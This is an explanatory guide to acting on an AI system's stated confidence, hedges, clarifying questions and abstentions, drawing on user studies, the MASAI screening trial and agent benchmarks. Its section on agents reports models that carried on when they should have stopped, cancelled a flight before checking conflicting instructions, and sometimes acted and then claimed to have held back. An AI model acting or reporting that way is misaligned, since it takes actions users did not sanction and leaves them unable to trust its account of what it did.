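If the corrected probability passes the action threshold and the record behind it covers cases like the new one, the user can act without a full check, but should still check a random sample of such cases. A user who has their own evidence should also form a view before looking at the system's answer.

The buyer can skip both the inquiry and the backup only when the chance of lateness is below 5.9%, and few orders qualify. Only orders from familiar suppliers with a stated confidence of 95% met that standard, and there were just 67 of them.

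### Checking a random sample

The buyer eventually learns of every late order from the goods-in log, but many other errors are found only if someone looks for them. If the buyer also has the system copy delivery dates from suppliers' emails and accepts every date it gives with high confidence, a wrong date could stay in the order book for months.

The buyer can check one accepted date in ten, chosen at random. If 4% of the accepted dates are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain nine or more errors about 2% of the time. If the error rate has tripled to 12%, the sample will contain that many about 86% of the time. Nine or more errors are therefore a good reason to go back to full checking until the buyer knows what changed.

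People usually choose which answers to check for reasons other than measuring how often the system is wrong. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that 14 always verified the answers and 39 never did. Many of the rest said they checked when the stakes were high. Checking high-stakes answers is a sensible way to prevent serious errors, but it can't show how often an ordinary-looking answer is wrong.

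Checking also gives users the feedback they need to adjust their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answers relied more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones. Without that feedback, people's confidence moved 43 to 46 percentage points towards the assistant's position, regardless of how accurate it had been.

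### Combining two independent views

Suppose the system's corrected probability that an order will arrive on time is 84%, and the buyer, who has just spoken to the supplier's warehouse manager, puts it at 90%. If the two estimates rest on different evidence, the combined probability is above 90%, which is higher than their average of 87%. This is because both estimates are well above the 65% base rate, so each adds a separate reason to expect the order on time.

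To combine them, the buyer adds their log-odds and subtracts those of the base rate:

combined log-odds = system's log-odds + buyer's log-odds − base-rate log-odds.

Both views already include the base rate, so subtracting it once avoids counting it twice. Here the result is 1.66 + 2.20 − 0.62 = 3.24, or 96%.

| Buyer's own view | Average with the system's 84% | Combined using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
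| 90% | 87% | 96% |
| 65% | 74.5% | 84% |
| 40% | 62% | 65% |

In the first row, the combined chance of lateness is 4%, which is low enough to skip the inquiry, although neither view alone would justify skipping it. In the second row, the buyer knows only the base rate, so the buyer should use the system's 84%, which averaging the two views would wrongly lower. In the third row, the two views almost exactly cancel, so the combined estimate is about the same as the base rate.

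The formula requires both views to be calibrated. If the buyer is overconfident, and only 80% of the orders they rate at 90% arrive on time, the combined figure should be 92%, and the inquiry is worth making after all. The buyer should therefore log their own probabilities and correct them the same way as the system's.

The views must also be independent among orders with the same outcome. Among orders that arrive on time, the buyer's figure should be no higher when the system's is higher, and the same should hold among late orders.

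Adding the log-odds fails if both views come from the same source. Suppose the buyer's 90% and the system's 84% are two readings of one email in which the supplier promises to deliver by 31 March. The buyer has nothing to add to the system's figure, so the probability should stay at 84%. Adding the log-odds would count the promise twice and give 96%. The buyer would then skip the inquiry and lose 3,200 dollars on average instead of 1,480.

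If the views share only some of their evidence, the buyer can add their log-odds and subtract the log-odds based on the shared part. Suppose the buyer and the system have both seen the email, but the buyer has also phoned the warehouse and the system has also analysed past deliveries. If 80% of orders with such a promise arrive on time, the combined log-odds are 1.66 + 2.20 − 1.39 = 2.47, or 92%. The base rate in the original formula is what two views share when they have no other evidence in common.

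Overlap can be easy to miss. If the buyer tells the system about the phone call and asks again, the new figure already includes the call, so the buyer should not add it again. A second AI model may have learned from much the same data as the first, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With a few hundred outcomes, the buyer can fit a logistic regression with both log-odds as inputs to estimate how much weight to give each, instead of guessing at the overlap.

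A view formed after reading the system's answer is unlikely to be independent of it. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examined whether people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards an AI's. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that the earlier study found a lasting shift, which worsened calibration for the majority who started out overconfident. The buyer should therefore write down a probability before opening the system's reply.

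It also helps if people know how good their own judgement is. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), some participants received help calibrating their self-confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, they chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's, more often than other participants did.

### How people respond to confidence

People tend to follow a confident system even when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles.

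On eight puzzles, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, and the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles, the researchers reversed the confidence, and accuracy rose by only two points. By the study's measure, people were about three times as prone to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the wrong advice sounded confident.

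The two sets that Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated and miscalibrated differ more than those names suggest. High-confidence answers were always right in the calibrated set and always wrong in the miscalibrated one. An ordinary overconfident system, such as one that is right 84% of the time when it states 95% confidence, falls between these extremes. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference in results may come from the puzzles.

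In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested smaller errors in stated confidence. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's stated confidence averaged 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). Advice from the calibrated version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident version and 6.5 for the underconfident one, so a ten-point error in average confidence reduced the benefit by more than a third. Only 26% of those with the overconfident version noticed that it was overconfident.

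Readers can also infer confidence that the system never stated. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three older models, including GPT-3.5, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. People generally overestimated it. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of only 59% to 60%, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' own token probabilities. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were right.

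Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 54% with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 57% when people saw only the answer and a short statement of how sure the model was, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Showing people explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence made their estimates more accurate. It did not improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. When they rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. A reader with no independent evidence may recognize that an answer is doubtful but be unable to find a better one.

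A confidence label can have much less influence than these results suggest. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues showed each person one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or links to sources. On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so most people could not tell when the chatbot was wrong, even when it recommended five times the usual starting dose.

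After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, while the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. However, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence (0.57 points against 0.41), perhaps partly because it had started higher. Each person rated a single screenshot and made no decision, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people use confidence over many answers.

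The effects may have been small partly because people disagreed about what "confidence" meant. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the text that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Systems should therefore display "85% chance that this answer is correct" instead of just "85%".

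A system's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly surer when the AI was more certain, and adding explanations made no difference.

#### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Having an AI's answer available can also stop people from admitting they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

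In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it. Some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

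Small payments helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and were right more often. But in the experiment where they saw a reminder of the payments before every question, they still declined to answer only 8% of the time with the AI, compared with 41% without it. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

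Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, so these figures do not measure the harm from a typical chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people become as unwilling to decline when the advice is mostly right. Stronger models also answered many of the film questions correctly. Still, the experiments add a reason to form a view first, even if the user only writes down "I don't know". A user who writes that knows the decision will rest entirely on the system's record.

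### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system's score can safely be used to decide how much human checking a case receives. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system, Transpara, first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

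| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first three rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The procedure with AI cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms.

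Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the lighter checking was safe, because doctors may still have missed dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the 12% reduction as non-significant.

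Transpara's score ranks examinations by how suspicious they look and does not state a probability of cancer. Its makers set the scale to put about a tenth of all examinations at each level, so a 10 means the images are among the most suspicious tenth. In earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in that group. If the same was true in the trial, screening found cancer in about 6% of women with a score of 10 and in fewer than 0.1% of the others. The ranking was enough to choose which examinations a second radiologist should read.

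Besides routing cases, the system marked suspicious areas on the images when the score was 8 to 10, and radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The marks may explain many of the extra cancers found. The trial didn't test the marks and the routing separately, so a system that only routes cases might do worse.

The radiologists partly followed the rule of forming a view first. They could see the overall score throughout, but they read each image before turning on the marks. They also read every image, which was wise because more than half of the interval cancers in the earlier studies came from women with scores below 10. MASAI therefore supports replacing two checks with one when the score is reassuring, which is a smaller step than removing checks altogether.

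A hospital that updates the software should test the routing again. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of the system gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

### Whether to display the calibrated figure

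If people misjudge probabilities, a calibrated figure may not lead them to the best decision. Some researchers have therefore tried displaying a different one.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people's final decisions became more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it should have. This can happen because people often give advice too little weight. Suppose someone starts at 50% and moves only half as far in log-odds as the advice warrants. A calibrated 80% would move them only to 67%, but displaying 94% instead would move them to the correct 80%.

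Nizri and colleagues' own correction comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risky choices. It holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. For a displayed probability p, the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a displayed 90% feels like 79% and a displayed 10% feels like 17%. The correction inverts the formula, so a true 79% appears as about 90%.

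Researchers tested calibrated forecasts, with and without a prospect-theory correction, on 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of possible rain and 175 deciding whether to approve loans. Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the forecasts. Adding the correction made them follow more closely, though people did not report trusting the system more. The study did not measure whether the decisions were better, and following a forecast closely is not always right. For example, a low chance of rain is a reason to cancel only for someone who has an easy indoor alternative.

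For teaching, it may be best for an AI to understate its confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged the chance that white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw its original probabilities, which were overly cautious, some saw a calibrated version, and others saw only its verdict. Later, without the AI, only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before. The calibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041.

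These novices had been far too certain. An accurate AI's calibrated figures are mostly near 0% or 100%, so they gave the novices no example of caution. The novices learned to be less certain in general, but they were not clearly better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They were tested in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

A display that exaggerates the system's confidence to improve one decision could teach its user the wrong level of certainty for later ones. It is also dishonest, since a user who sees 94% won't know that the calibrated probability is 80%. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects covert misreporting, even though its results favour a distorted display for teaching. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any adjusted figure with its purpose. It is a separate question whether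 an exaggerated figure still works once people know it is exaggerated.

Users may learn to discount an AI system's exaggerated confidence. In Li and Steyvers' coloured-dot experiment, people who received regular feedback soon adjusted for an overconfident AI. A developer who then exaggerates the system's confidence further to restore its influence on users will mislead new users even more.

Discounting can also go too far. In a second city-photo experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. This time 74% recognized the overconfidence, and they accepted less wrong advice. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more good advice. Their overall results did not improve significantly.

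Exaggeration that people had not yet noticed helped in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tests but hurt in the first city-photo experiment. The most likely explanation is that it helps people who would otherwise give the advice too little weight and harms those who already give it enough. Fregosi and colleagues also cite their puzzles as a warning against exaggeration, but that evidence is weaker. Exaggerating every figure still leaves the more reliable answers with the higher figures, whereas on their miscalibrated puzzles the less reliable answers had the higher figures.

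A single adjustment also can't suit users with different costs and habits. For an order with a 16% chance of being late, the prospect-theory correction would display about 9.5%, which might feel like 16% to a colleague who judges by instinct. But a buyer who can't inquire and compares the figure with a calculated threshold of 15% would wrongly skip the backup. Displaying the calibrated 16% lets each user apply their own threshold, and an interface can show the expected cost of each option beside it to help them decide.

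An honest way to adapt the figure is to correct it separately for users who know different things, as in the example of the buyer's familiar and new suppliers. In their card-guessing experiment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the best accuracy people could reach if they always gave more weight to higher confidence. This maximum was lower in groups whose own confidence was less aligned with the AI's. Correcting the AI's confidence separately for each group can remove that disadvantage.

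## Responding when the system hesitates

The right response to a hesitation depends on what kind it is. Suppose a buyer asks an AI system whether order 120 will arrive by 31 March. The system could give a low probability, hedge about one step of the journey, ask which warehouse the buyer means, or say it doesn't know. Phoning the supplier would help in some of these cases but waste time in others.

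| Kind of hesitation | Example | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | "40% likely to arrive on time" | Check if that is worth the cost; otherwise use the corrected figure, or the base rate if there is no record |
| Hedge on one step | "It left on time, but I'm not sure how long customs will take" | Check the customs time |
| Clarifying question | "Which warehouse is it going to?" | Supply the fact, then check the answer against the whole request |
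| Abstention | "I have no information about this supplier" | Use another source, such as the carrier |
| Pause in a task | "I am about to cancel the order. Shall I go on?" | Review the step before approving it, especially if nobody can undo it |
| Policy refusal | "I can't give out a driver's home address" | Draw no conclusion about the delivery |

A low probability is sometimes a firm prediction. If the record supports a 5% chance that order 120 will be on time, the buyer can order a backup without checking, because the order is 95% likely to be late. But if the system gives 5% confidence to its answer to an open question, such as which port the goods left from, the buyer learns that the answer is probably wrong but not which port is right.

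An AI system may decline a question because it lacks the answer (abstention) or because it is following a rule (refusal), and the two can look alike. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model decline the same easy question in both ways by adjusting its internal activity. They asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. One adjustment produced the false reply that there was no record of any such person, and the other produced "I can't provide information on that." A user who gets the second reply can't tell which reason applies and should ask.

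### When to stop looking for certainty

A forecast of 50% may be the best anyone can make. The buyer can ask the system which fact would change its forecast most, and whether anyone knows that fact yet. If the fact is whether the goods have left the factory, the buyer can phone to find out, but nobody can know today how dock workers will vote tomorrow.

The buyer can still make a good decision at 50%. At the costs used earlier, ordering a backup is clearly better than going without one, and a visit from the agent that revealed the outcome would be cheaper still. But if the agent could only report that the vote was still open, the buyer would pay for the visit and then order the backup anyway. The buyer should stop seeking information when nothing they could learn in time would change the decision, or when finding out would cost more than it would save.

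A 50% forecast can also be very informative. Among the buyer's orders, 35% are late, so a 50% chance of lateness is a moderate warning. If one in fifty suppliers usually goes bankrupt in a year, a 50% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt this year would be a much stronger warning.

### Testing hesitation against outcomes

The simplest test of a hedge is to compare how often answers with and without it are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each model received 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

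Answers with a hedge such as "I think" were wrong 64% of the time, but answers without one were still wrong 40% of the time. About 17% of all answers had a hedge. Someone who checked only those would have caught 25% of the errors, compared with 17% from checking the same number at random. The researchers had asked for concise answers and turned the models' reasoning off or as low as it would go, which may have removed some hedges.

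Different hedges also deserve separate counts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) groups claims that two models made from memory by the words they used:

| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: right | Llama: share of answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 80% | 42% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28% | 10% | 30% |
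| None of these | 68% | 59% | 29% | 61% |

When Qwen's answers included wording about confidence, that wording was a good guide to which answers were right. But answers without such wording were right much less often than those Qwen labeled certain, so a reader should not take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

The buyer can run the same test on a modest sample. Suppose the buyer checks 100 of the system's answers about contract terms and finds 20 errors. Eight of the 20 hedged answers are wrong (40%), compared with 12 of the 80 unhedged answers (15%). If hedges were unrelated to errors, eight or more errors would fall among the hedged answers in only about one sample in 55. Six errors among the hedged answers would be much weaker evidence, because six or more would occur there by chance about one time in six.

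Now suppose the system ends all 100 answers with "please verify this". Of these hedged answers, 20% are wrong, and there are no unhedged answers to compare them with. The advice may be sound, but it doesn't help the buyer choose which answers to verify.

For a system that gives probabilities, the equivalent test is to plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. Sadi and colleagues use the standard terms for these, selective risk and coverage. The buyer can work them out from the 400 scored claims by accepting only orders above some level of stated confidence:

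| Orders the buyer accepts as on time | Share of all orders | Late orders among them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% only | 25% | 16% |
| 80% and above | 50% | 21.5% |
| 60% and above | 75% | 28.3% |
| All | 100% | 35% |

If the system's confidence were useless, the error rate would stay near 35% no matter how many orders the buyer accepted. If it sorted the orders perfectly, the rate would be zero until the buyer had accepted all of the 65% that arrived on time.

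Both the share of all questions answered wrongly and the error rate among answered questions are necessary, because a system can make fewer errors just by answering less. When Sadi and colleagues removed the key detail from the questions, the models asked for it or declined to answer on a third of them. The error rate among the questions they did answer rose from 39% to 52%, even though the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 38.5% to 34.5%.

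Clarifying questions need their own column in the log. Two people scored 1,420 replies, and at first they agreed in marking many requests for the missing detail as wrong answers. A later review reclassified 247 of the replies as abstentions. Without that review, the models would have looked worse for asking sensible questions.

### Whose threshold an abstention reflects

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses 9. A system that is right with probability p can expect

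p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

points from answering. This is positive only when p is above 90%, so below that the system should abstain. If an error loses λ points instead of 9, answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which gives

abstention threshold = λ / (1 + λ).

This is the same action threshold, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer and 1 for withholding a right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calculates the penalty from the threshold instead. For a test in which models should answer only when their confidence is above t, it proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers and stating t in the instructions.

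The buyer can find the penalty, λ, that fits their own decision. A wrongly skipped visit costs them 16 times as much as a needless one, so λ is 16. A visit is worthwhile when the chance of lateness is above 1/17 (5.9%), so the buyer should skip it only when the chance of an on-time arrival is above 16/17 (94.1%). A colleague who loses only as much from an error as they gain from a right answer has a threshold of 50%, so one system that abstains at a fixed level can't suit them both.

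Models seem to have their own confidence cut-offs for abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The prompt advised caution but gave no threshold, and the models tended to abstain where their confidence had been low. When the researchers strengthened the signal for confidence inside Gemma 3, it abstained less often, which suggests that the signal helps to cause the decision. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions under the same prompt. None of these cut-offs was based on the consequences of a wrong answer or an abstention for the user.

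Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not change its threshold, the confidence it needs before it answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 then-leading models penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, much as Wang and colleagues had found. But Kumaran and colleagues got models to abstain more or less often by telling them to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give it only if the rating was above a stated level. Perhaps the models could follow a stated threshold but did not work one out from a penalty.

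Most users are safest not relying on the system's own threshold for answering. The buyer can ask the system for its best answer and the probability that the answer is right, even when it is unsure, then correct that probability and apply the 94.1% threshold themselves. If the system abstained, the buyer wouldn't know whether its confidence was 20% or 90%.

#### Reinforced Hesitation

A developer can also build the penalty into training. Ordinary training on problems with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing never lowers the score. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error.

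Researchers first trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so it had learned roughly which ones it could solve. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle, which avoided errors but made it useless.

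The method worked less sharply on competition-style mathematics problems with a larger Qwen model. The last two columns below apply two different penalties to the same results:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 problems if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 77 | −14 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 31 |
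| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 38 |

The most cautious version gives up a quarter of the right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm. The version with a penalty of 1 looks like the best choice for ordinary use, since it nearly halves the errors and loses one right answer in a hundred.

Training a separate model for every user would be impractical. Mohamadi and colleagues tried a single model that read the penalty in the prompt, but it responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success. It argues that the size of the reward gives a model little direct signal for distinguishing confidence targets, so its method varies the targets on a schedule during training. The resulting model adjusts when it answers and when it abstains to match the target the user states.

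An abstention from a model of this kind is also a good reason to try again. When the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% because random variation led it to a different line of reasoning. Repeating the question works because the model has learned to answer only when its confidence is fairly high. Repeating a question until an ordinary chatbot answers may only produce a guess, so the buyer would do better to ask the carrier.

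### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can set two thresholds for an AI system's score and send every case between them to a specialist. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) simulated this using past retinal scans from patients with an eye disease that can destroy central vision. The AI system gave each scan a score from 0 to 100, which was used to decide whether the patient needed another injection. The system would have decided cases with scores below 33 or above 64, and a person would have decided the rest.

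The system decided 78.4% of the scans, and 92.3% of those decisions matched the experts' verdict. The table compares these scans with the ones in the middle range, showing the errors the system would have made if it had decided those too.

| Scans | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the system | 323 | 25 | 8% |
| Sent to a person | 89 | 22 | 25% |
| All | 412 | 47 | 11% |

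The system was about three times as likely to be wrong on scans in the middle range as on other scans, so its hesitation was informative. Rothaus and colleagues report that 59% of errors (36 of 61) fell in that range. Those 36 include 14 errors on scans for which something other than the image decided the treatment, such as the patient's refusal. Without them, the share is 47% (22 of 47).

The result does not show how many errors a hospital would avoid, because nobody measured how well specialists did on the 89 scans alone. Across all the scans, their routine decisions matched the final verdict 93% of the time, and they probably did worse on the hard ones. The researchers also chose the middle range using the same scans on which they tested it. Senior experts re-examined the cases where the system and the specialist had disagreed, but only 25 of the cases where they had agreed, so they may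 have missed some mistakes that both made.

In 20 of the 25 remaining errors, a patient who needed an injection would not have got one. The range covers estimated chances of injection from 20% to 80%, which gives missed and needless injections equal weight. A hospital that considers missed injections worse should extend the range downwards, though this would give its specialists more work.

### Agents that should stop

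An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as email or a booking site, can do damage by failing to hesitate. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task but not the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero.

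The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should not. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when the evidence conflicted.

| What agents did when they should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped and said so | 59.9% |
| Stopped without explaining | 17.8% |
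| Carried on | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last row is the smallest and the most dangerous, because the user is told that nothing has happened when something has. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs where the task involved changing something. In another common failure, agents acted before checking for problems. Asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven models cancelled the first flight before noticing that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other.

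Agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. When the problem came to light during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign.

These models date from May 2026 or earlier, and their successors may do better. Newer Claude models were 13 percentage points better at stopping than older ones, and newer Gemini models were 22 points better. But newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks and worse at stopping, so agents don't necessarily become more careful as they become more capable.

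If the buyer's agent pauses before it cancels order 120, the buyer should find out why before approving. Because the agent may not pause, it is safer to set up its tools so that cancelling an order or sending a payment always requires a person's approval, and to have the agent confirm that the second supplier has stock before it cancels with the first. Afterwards, the buyer should check the log of actions as well as the agent's closing message.

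### How people respond to hedges and questions

People take some hedges more seriously than others. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions. Most also saw answers based on those of Microsoft's 2023 search chatbot, half of them wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and for others, with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

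| Version | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with personal hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | – | 74% |

Only the personal hedges had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people warier of a system that was wrong half the time. People with no AI did just as well as those who saw the hedges. With a system that is nearly always right, the same wariness could lead people to reject good answers.

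Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily make people check more carefully. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, also used medical questions and an AI that was right half the time. They divided 192 people into four groups. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw either one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

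People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% versus 67%). People who saw a figure for each step checked less, opening a link on 32% of questions versus 56%, perhaps because the breakdown made it look as if someone had already checked the answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Marking one step as uncertain shows users what to check, but it helps only if they then consult something other than the answer itself.

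Clarifying questions can have a similar effect. The buyer should answer them, since the models that Sadi and colleagues tested made many more errors when they guessed at a missing detail. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people become less careful after answering. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement.

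People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the correct recommendations unchanged (76% against 61%), but they also accepted more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%).

Faults were hardest to spot when they concerned something the system had asked about. People accepted the recommendation 60% of the time in those cases, compared with 43% when the fault concerned something else. For example, a person who said they would rather install the lock themselves might be recommended a self-installation lock that would take two weeks to arrive, missing their deadline. The recommendation reflected the answer they had just given, which may have made the deadline easy to overlook. The buyer should therefore still check the date and the quantity after telling the system which warehouse should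 receive order 120.

### What user ratings teach a system

People dislike abstentions even more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 questions each. Some answers were correct and some fabricated, and most participants also saw a few replies of "I am unable to answer that question." Satisfaction on a five-point scale averaged roughly 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for fabricated ones and 1.4 for abstentions. Participants rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so being fooled doesn't fully explain their preference for fabrications over abstentions.

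Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.2 to 1.9 when the system abstained twice, but made no significant difference when it abstained four times. Abstaining did not lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate. People are less willing to say "I don't know" themselves when they have an AI's answer, and they seem equally unwilling to accept that answer from the AI.

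This matters because developers use people's ratings to train models. Suppose a right answer earns a reward R, a wrong one W and an abstention A. Answering pays when pR + (1 − p)W is greater than A, that is, when

p > (A − W) / (R − W).

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the threshold for answering is 90%, as before. If the rewards are instead the satisfaction ratings, which are 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for wrong ones and 1.9 for the best-received abstention, the threshold is below zero, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores higher than abstaining. For the threshold to be 90%, people would have to rate abstentions about 3.7, almost as high as correct answers.

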